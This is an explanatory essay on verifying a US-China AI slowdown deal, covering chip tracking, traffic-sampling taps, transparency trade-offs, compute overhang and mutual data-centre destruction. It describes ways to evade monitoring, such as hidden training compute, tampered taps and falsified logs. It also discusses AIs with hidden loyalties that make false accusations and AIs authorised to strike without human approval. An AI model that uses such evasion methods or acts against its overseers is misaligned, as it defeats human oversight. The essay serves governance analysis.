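Inspectors can enforce a pacing limit only on AI development they know about. If the chatbot company's summer model fails its audit test, the company could keep training in a building it has never declared. A government could do the same on a larger scale, and each government has to worry that its rival already does. Any limit therefore needs some openness about where the chips are and what they are used for. But openness also spreads knowledge that a cheat could use. Separately, a long slowdown could make takeoff faster if the deal collapses.

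### Finding the chips

Inspection is easier because AI chips are physical objects and a few companies own most of them. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to base verification on compute. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that roughly 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so inspectors wouldn't have to search people's laptops.

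Only a few companies design these chips, and only a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A* proposes that the United States and China order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and most of the other chips should be traceable through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects 98.5% of them to be found.

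Some of this work could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a more advanced method, each chip would prove its location remotely, which needs fewer visits but more trust in the chip.

The scale of chip smuggling suggests that 98.5% would be hard to reach. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Kokotajlo worries that China's government may not know where these chips are, in which case it couldn't prove that it was obeying a deal even if it wanted to. He thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly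 or repeal them, because weak enforcement encourages smuggling.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors also need to know whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model. Training usually spreads one model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while answering a customer takes much less communication. Slow connections between chips can therefore hamper training while still letting the data centre serve customers well. Experiments in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support this idea. The hardware firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits the connections between trays of chips.

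Reinforcement learning could weaken this check, because much of the work is generating and scoring answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer might do the generating and scoring in monitored data centres and calculate the changes to the model in a small hidden one. The developer would still have to keep sending updated models back through the slow connections.

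A network tap copies the traffic into and out of a group of chips, which gives inspectors more information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the owner first commits to a record of the traffic, so it can't change the record later. Inspectors then choose random samples and check them in an isolated facility. They could, for example, rerun an approved model on a sampled request and see whether it gives the recorded answer.

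Each government might suspect the other of tampering with the tap, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a design with no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter copies the light in an optical fibre, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the design needs. Another device removes any messages hidden in the timing of the traffic.

Random checks work well against large violations. If inspectors check one record in 10,000, a single illegal record will almost certainly escape. But a training run that leaves 50,000 illegal records has less than a 1% chance of escaping every check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that inspectors need to catch a secret cheat only once.

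The equipment would be fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, considers verification workable and recommends research now to reduce its costs and security risks. But much of the engineering is behind schedule. *Fides*, which describes an open-source test version of a network tap, reports that Amodo's own review of 17 strands of work found six not started and seven not on track. If a takeoff began in 2027, inspectors would probably have to rely on chip counts, cameras and simple limits on connections.

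### Who needs to see the results?

Governments could check each other without publishing anything. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one country run an agreed program on its secret data and show another country only the result. The other country can confirm that that program ran on the right data. For instance, China could learn that an American training run had stayed under a compute limit without learning how the training worked.

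This suits rules that a computer can check, such as a cap on compute, but it is less useful when someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar experiment is dangerous. Kokotajlo also worries that a company audited once a month could do what it likes between visits. With a live public log, rivals could notice a suspicious experiment almost immediately.

A pacing limit can work with filtered transparency, but checking for hidden loyalties works best when everything is public. For example, both governments could use a cryptographic proof to confirm that the summer chatbot had used no more compute than the deal allowed. A candidate's supporters couldn't use that proof to find out whether the chatbot was working against them.

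### What openness gives a covert project

The AI Futures Project estimates leakage at 67% under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. These estimates matter most for covert projects, whose gains also depend on how many new algorithms the legal companies invent.

The table assumes that the percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, so half of a hundredfold improvement is tenfold. The middle column assumes that a strict limit allows only a tenfold improvement in algorithms over five years. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the recent rate of about threefold a year, which compounds to 243-fold over five years.

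| Option | Covert project's gain if algorithms improve 10-fold | Covert project's gain if algorithms improve 243-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | 4.7-fold | 40-fold |
| Filtered transparency | 3-fold | 13-fold |
| Algorithmic security | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

Plan A estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading labs had before the deal. A 40-fold gain from leaks would more than make up for that, but a 4.7-fold gain would not. Total transparency is therefore much safer when the limit also holds back new algorithms, as Plan A's does.

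In one worked example, China's Communist Party builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station. The data centre has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Epoch AI's median estimate suggests smugglers had already brought more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China by 2025, though presumably most of those chips are doing ordinary work and would be hard to gather in one place.

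By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute would go about five times slower, so a takeoff that takes the lab one year would take the project about five. Leaked algorithms would shorten that time. *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate, that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo points out that anyone who fears small covert projects should fear the large open ones even more. If 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, an unrestricted company could probably do it in a few months. This is a good argument for some limit, but it doesn't settle how much research governments should publish once the limit is in force.

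The authors estimate a roughly 10% chance that a covert project will reach AI better than top human experts by 2040 without being detected. Such a project would be an especially good place to plant a hidden loyalty, since outsiders would have no training record to examine. But by their estimates, the limit is more likely to fail in public, with about a 50% chance that the deal will collapse or become much weaker by 2040.

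### The compute that piles up

Tom Davidson thinks that if a deal to slow down collapses, the world could be worse off than if it had never slowed down. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), he compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The plan holds software back from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centres. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then breaks down, everyone can use the new hardware to race.

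Davidson says the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, which he gave Lawfare in August, puts the figure at about three. If compute has grown *C*-fold and each tenfold increase multiplies the speed by *s*, the takeoff goes *s*^(log₁₀ *C*) times faster. For a takeoff that would have taken a year before the deal, the two figures give these results:

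| Growth in compute during the deal | Takeoff if tenfold compute means 3 times the speed | Takeoff if tenfold compute means 5 times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 10 weeks |
| 100-fold | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 10,000-fold | 4½ days | 14 hours |

Both figures are guesses. The choice between them makes little difference to auditors by 2033. A three-week audit would fit twice into six weeks but not into two, and METR's twelve-week assessment wouldn't fit into either.

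The higher figure does make covert projects less worrying. If compute matters that much, a takeoff that would take one year with full compute would take about eleven years with a thirtieth of it, rather than the five implied by the lower figure. A critic of Plan A therefore can't assume the higher figure for one danger and the lower figure for the other.

One reply to Davidson is that extra chips can't shorten experiments that have to happen one after another. Suppose these take four weeks of a one-year takeoff. If everything else goes 25 times faster, the takeoff lasts about six weeks, instead of the two it would last if the experiments sped up too. Even with unlimited compute, it would last four weeks. AIs might find ways around some of these delays, but they would need time to find out whether their shortcuts worked. This makes a one-day takeoff hard to believe, though four weeks would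 still be very little time to check anything.

Unused algorithms accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies must publish even the algorithms they are banned from using, and anyone who breaks the deal could start using those immediately. Total transparency makes this worse, because every company and government already has the algorithms and doesn't need to steal them.

By the 2030s, many more projects would have enough compute and knowledge for a fast takeoff. Davidson worries that this would make the pause unstable. If a rival could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, a government might break the deal first out of fear.

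How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Davidson says that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff, Plan A might remove the shortage and create the danger it was meant to prevent. However, people would start the later race knowing more about alignment, and with several years of published research to draw on.

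### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A addresses the overhang through mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal breaks down, the United States and China can each destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Both would then have roughly as much compute as they had before it.

The simplest method is a kill switch. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Since someone might hack or secretly disable the switches, the plan adds a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country's troops could easily seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the owners would wreck their chips before letting an enemy take them. He thinks this is less likely to start a world war than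 Chinese missiles hitting data centres near Washington.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if it was chosen as a soft target. Kokotajlo answers that the location is negotiable, and that some countries would welcome the money and the influence over AI.

Davidson doubts that anyone would detect a violation in time. If detection took several days, the takeoff might already be over, or the defector might have copied its best models and algorithms to somewhere safe. The defector could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, though he admits that people who want to strengthen the system also need to study its weaknesses. Kokotajlo relies on the live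 public logs, which are probably the fastest way to notice a violation unless the defector has found a way to falsify them.

Destroying the data centres might take too long as well. The defector could disable its kill switches in advance, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson proposes keeping each country's military far from its own data centres. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of China but not the United States, Americans would have to trust China to destroy them, even though China and Europe might be working together.

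### Would anyone go through with it?

Davidson worries most that governments could destroy a cheating country's data centres in time but would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects the other to retaliate, but here the fear of retaliation would protect the country that cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own, so it might do nothing or join the race.

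Enforcing a limit would also do more economic damage every year. To stop a defector from rebuilding quickly, a rival would have to destroy the defector's chip factories and the robots that could build new ones. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying whole industries.

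Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge but considers this useful, because he doesn't want countries to destroy each other's compute over a tariff. For less serious disputes, they would use ordinary pressure, such as trade restrictions or an Olympic boycott. The threat only has to stop projects so frightening that a rival would rather wreck its own economy than let them continue.

Kokotajlo accepts that this leaves a gap. A new president might favour rapid progress after some real advances in alignment, and American companies might start letting their AIs improve themselves. Other governments might have doubts but not be frightened enough to act. The United States would then go ahead despite their threats, and everyone else could only hope that it went well. He still thinks this would be much better than the present race, because people would have had several more years to study the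 systems and criticise the companies' safety cases.

This reply is more convincing for misalignment than for hidden loyalties. Years of public research might give other governments good reason to think an American AI was unlikely to turn on its makers. But they would also need to know whether it was secretly loyal to the president, and they might have only days to decide.

As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but people would first have to be sure that the AIs had no hidden loyalties. AIs secretly loyal to one government could ignore its violations and falsely accuse its rival. So this fix depends on checking AIs for hidden loyalties, which a pacing limit is supposed to give people time to do.

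Mutual destruction has one advantage over other ways of stopping AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that it would let a few powers stop everyone's AI, including their own. He considers this safer than letting them cut off countries they dislike while exempting themselves.

### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, countries would need years to build the extra compute. Each would have less reason to fear a sudden takeoff, so the pause might be more stable.

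The drawback is that progress would come from algorithms, which are harder to understand and control than hardware. Davidson accepts that large models with readable chains of thought are probably safer than smaller ones that use opaque reasoning. Kokotajlo expects new kinds of AI to cause more alignment problems than bigger versions of familiar ones. A shortage of chips would also make readable but inefficient designs harder to run. And nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm the way a government can destroy a data centre.

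This choice also affects how much openness is safe. If software kept improving at its recent rate and companies published everything, a covert project could gain about 40-fold from leaks in five years. Davidson would therefore protect algorithms better and favour ones that work only with large amounts of compute. Companies could also design software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware. But if more algorithms were secret, fewer outsiders could check models for hidden loyalties, and the models' reasoning might also be harder to read. A hardware limit would make a broken deal less dangerous, but the public would be less able to check AI while the deal lasted.

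Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he leans towards starting with a hardware limit because it is easier to reverse. If opaque models prove too hard to align, governments can allow more chips, although building them will take time. If they build the chips first and then find that verification doesn't work, they will have to persuade people to destroy very valuable property. His argument seems right if software progress is slow. A government that let companies freely adopt new algorithms in the meantime would lose the option of going back.

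Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told 80,000 Hours that Davidson's concerns were real and that he would be very happy with a version of the plan that banned new data centres. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's scenario, a participant guessed that tight restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving. A co-author of the plan called this approach competitive with the published version.

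### What China would gain

Davidson's other large worry is that Plan A would help China catch up. In the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. China goes from a tenth of American compute to more than half, and total transparency gives it the algorithms as well. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race. Davidson fears that this could lead to a single global dictator, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

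Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. And if Chinese spies already have the American companies' secrets, as he assumes, publication would give away less than it seems. But China would still gain a great deal from a nearly sixfold increase in its compute relative to the United States. The authors accept some of this gain deliberately, because they want several countries to have advanced AI so that no single government can control it.

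If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, China would lose most of the compute it gained under the deal. In the scenario, each country keeps some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, in the same proportions as before the deal. China would therefore return to a tenth of American compute, though it would keep the published algorithms and probably have better chip technology than before. Because a collapse would strengthen the United States relative to China, China's threat to destroy the data centres is less believable than America's.

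The two countries might not agree on the shares. Some commentators on Plan A predict that China would accept equality but not permanent second place, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. The countries could also bargain over the stored chips. A larger reserve for China would make its threat more believable and the deal easier for it to sign, but American politicians would have to defend a deal that would leave their main rival in a better position if it failed.
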